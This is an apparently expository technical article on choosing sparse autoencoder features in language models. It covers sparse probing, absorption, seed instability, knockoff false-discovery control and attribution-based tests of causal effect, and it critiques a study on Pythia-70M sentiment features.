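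Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues compared selection methods in 2023, before SAEs were common, using individual neurons in seven Pythia models. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probed for over 100 properties of text, such as its language or a word's part of speech. Their most thorough method, optimal sparse probing, uses an exact solver to find the best k neurons. These are the average F1 scores on new data, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect:

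| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Lasso-penalised regression | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The exact solver gained at most about one point over mean difference and took 180 times as long. It searched only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, so it could not find a neuron outside that set that is useful only in combination with others. It also often reached its 60-second limit before proving that its answer was the best. The result shows that a fast ranking is good enough for prediction, as forward selection is in regression, but it does not show that the fast methods find the right neurons.

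In later tests on Gemma 2 9B, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that the top 10 to 50 SAE features by mean difference had lower peak scores but a higher average than the full set of features.

### Splitting and absorption

SAE features are often related in ways that make selection harder. In feature splitting, one general feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger one. In absorption, a specific feature activates instead of a general one on some inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

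Absorption happens because it makes the activations sparser. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" are directions at right angles, and the word "lion" contains one unit of each. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2. A single feature pointing midway between them could reconstruct the same vector with an activation, and therefore a penalty, of 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one feature implies another, absorption can lower the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

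An invented example shows how this can lead a ranking to select redundant features. Feature A fires on 95% of words that start with L and misses only "lion", which makes up the other 5%. Feature B is a near-copy of A that fires on 90% of the words, all of which A already covers. Feature C fires only on "lion". None of the three fires on words that start with other letters. Ranking by activation frequency selects A and B, which together cover 95% of the L words. Forward selection picks A and then C, which together cover all of them.

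Near-copies cause the opposite problem when the aim is to change the model's behaviour. A sparse probe may keep one feature from a split group and drop the others, even though they also affect the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting the top-ranked features was not the best way to steer, and suggested adding related split features.

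### Different seeds, different features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different dictionaries, so the result may be unstable even before features are selected. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder vectors. The SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features in Pythia-160M and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds in Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear interpretations, so a single run probably misses some meaningful features.

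Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. The results depended on how the SAE enforces sparsity:

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
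|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps the k largest activations) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations least well. Training TopK for longer reduced its share of unstable features, but only to about 8% after 10 billion tokens. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the matching criterion here was easier to meet, since it compared only decoder vectors and allowed several features to match the same one.

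Individual unstable features matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features raised the model's prediction error much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features fire less often. As a group, though, unstable features from different seeds spanned much the same part of the activation space. Different SAEs seem to divide that region along different axes, so a researcher may be able to reproduce the region but not the individual features.

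Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence to the many local optima of SAE training. Local optima are also a classical complaint about stepwise selection. Testing the chosen features on new prompts wouldn't reveal the seed dependence, because the dictionary stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues used a remedy that resembles voting across runs. They pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often, and trained briefly from there. The resulting dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance.

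### How knockoffs work

Even with a fixed dictionary, a search over thousands of features will find some that match the label by chance. Knockoffs limit the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of selected features that are false. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) introduced the method for linear regression. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, extended it to any relationship between the features and the label, provided the analyst knows the joint distribution of the features. They call a feature null, or false, if it gives no further information about the label once all the other features are known. The method has three steps:

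1. Without using the labels, make a fake copy of every feature. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged.
2. Fit one model to the features and copies together, such as a lasso-penalised regression. For each feature j, calculate W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|, where b_j is the coefficient of the real feature and b̃_j that of its copy.
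3. For a target rate q, find the smallest t > 0 for which (1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ q. Select every feature with W_j at or above that t.

The copies have to keep the correlations between features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and only x₂ affects the label. Although x₁ is null, it is correlated with the label through x₂. A proper copy of x₁ also has a correlation of 0.6 with x₂, so it is equally correlated with the label. A copy made by shuffling the values of x₁ would have no correlation with x₂, so x₁ could score higher than its copy despite being null.

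A null feature and its copy are interchangeable, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive values come from null features. The analyst must fit the model to the real features and their copies together. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) points out that fitting a model to only the real features and then replacing one with its copy breaks this symmetry.

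Suppose twelve features have these values of W:

3.0, 2.6, 2.1, 1.9, 1.5, −1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, −0.4

| t | W ≥ t | W ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

With q = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6 and the method selects ten features, but with q = 0.1 it selects none. Because of the added 1 in the formula, the method either selects at least ten features or selects none when q = 0.1.

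The copies should also differ as much as possible from their originals, or the model can't distinguish between them. For normally distributed features with a variance of 1, the simplest construction gives every feature a correlation of 1 − s with its own copy, where s is either twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix or 1, whichever is smaller. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.4, so each feature has a correlation of only 0.2 with its copy. If x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, each would have a correlation of 0.98 with its copy. Since s is the same for all features, one pair of nearly identical features in a dictionary would weaken the test for every feature.

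### Knockoffs on Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to SAE features for sentiment. The study used features from layer 3 of Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. That was too few sentences to reliably estimate the covariance of all 32,768 SAE features, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. Enkhbayar ​made the knockoff copies with the simple construction for normally distributed features, adding a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, and obtained the W values from a lasso-penalised logistic regression on the 512 features and their 512 copies.

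At a target rate of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 of the 512 features (25%). The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or below. The selected features had an average W of 0.363, 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rejected ones.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious. The second figure doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the threshold without being null. W was positive for 332 of the 512 features, so it was negative for at most 180. If W is equally likely to be positive or negative for null features, at most about 360 features are null. That leaves at least about 150 relevant features, more than the method selected.

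The ratio of 5.4 is also less impressive than it looks, because selecting the largest values guarantees a gap. Taking the top quarter of random, normally distributed values would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar interprets the most negative features as actively misleading, but about half of all null features would be negative by chance. The reported accuracy of 77.4% is for the training sentences, so it doesn't show how well the features predict sentiment in new ones.

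### What the guarantee covers

The FDR is an average over repeated experiments, so a target of 0.1 doesn't mean that at most 10% of these 129 features are false, although Enkhbayar suggests researchers could report that. The experiment also used only one random seed.

The guarantee also depends on the copies, which are normally distributed, whereas SAE activations are far from normal. The feature with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2% of the sentences and zero on the rest. A normally distributed copy would almost never be exactly zero, so it would be easy to distinguish from the original, which violates the swap condition. The paper describes the normal distribution as a stand-in for the real one, but elsewhere claims to make no assumption of normality.

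How much this matters is uncertain. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that the FDR rises in proportion to the error in modelling each feature given the others, so a good approximation raises it only slightly. But a bad one can raise it a lot, as in a simulation in *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) where the features came from a mixture of three normal distributions. Copies from a single normal distribution gave an FDR of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for valid copies.

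Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) are more encouraging. In *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, they prove that normal copies still control the FDR in large samples for some statistics that depend only on means and covariances. On categorical data on HIV mutations, the FDR stayed near or below its target of 0.2 in almost all cases. But Enkhbayar's test uses a penalised logistic regression, which depends on more than means and covariances, so their proof doesn't cover it. One could check the test directly by making up labels that depend on a known set of the real SAE features, running the method many times, and counting the false selections.

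The definition of a null feature also causes problems. If two features are exact duplicates, each is null given the other, even if both represent sentiment perfectly. Near-duplicates are not null, but the test has little power to detect them. Enkhbayar's experiment also tests each feature given only the other 511, so a feature could count as relevant because it is correlated with one of the 32,256 that the first cut removed.

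### Association and use

A feature can predict a label without affecting what the model does. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected features are associated with sentiment but may not be causally important. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier found neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation, but removing individual neurons had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts.

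*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two components always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first component predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that component alone does not affect the output. No amount of ordinary data can show which component the output depends on, because the two never vary independently. Gradients can show this when the network's weights are available, so Guo and colleagues propose choosing features by attribution.

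Guo and colleagues compared attribution with several scores that use only observed activations, on eleven tasks and four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. One of these scores, FDFI, allows for correlations between features, and they combined it with a standard FDR correction, so its aims resemble those of knockoffs. In one example, which they chose after seeing the results, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that FDFI ranked first hardly changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

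Overall, when removing a single feature had any effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. Part of the gap arises because the probe used activations only at the last token. It therefore predicted no change for features that didn't fire there, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

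They also used each score to choose up to ten features per task, then removed those features on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients for every model and task. The attribution sets also had larger effects on average than the FDFI sets in three of the four models, but not in Gemma-2-2B. This comparison favours attribution because attribution estimates the effect that the test measures. Attribution is a linear estimate, and it became inaccurate for most features when the intervention was five times a feature's highest observed activation.

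A researcher can use a fast score to find candidate features and then test their effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that steering worked better after discarding features with little of the expected effect on the output. Enkhbayar objects that testing 512 interventions without a correction would produce many false positives. A simple remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which for 512 tests would require a feature's average effect on new prompts to be at least 3.9 standard errors from zero. This test measures whether the network's output depends on the feature, and it doesn't require fake copies or a model of how the features are distributed.
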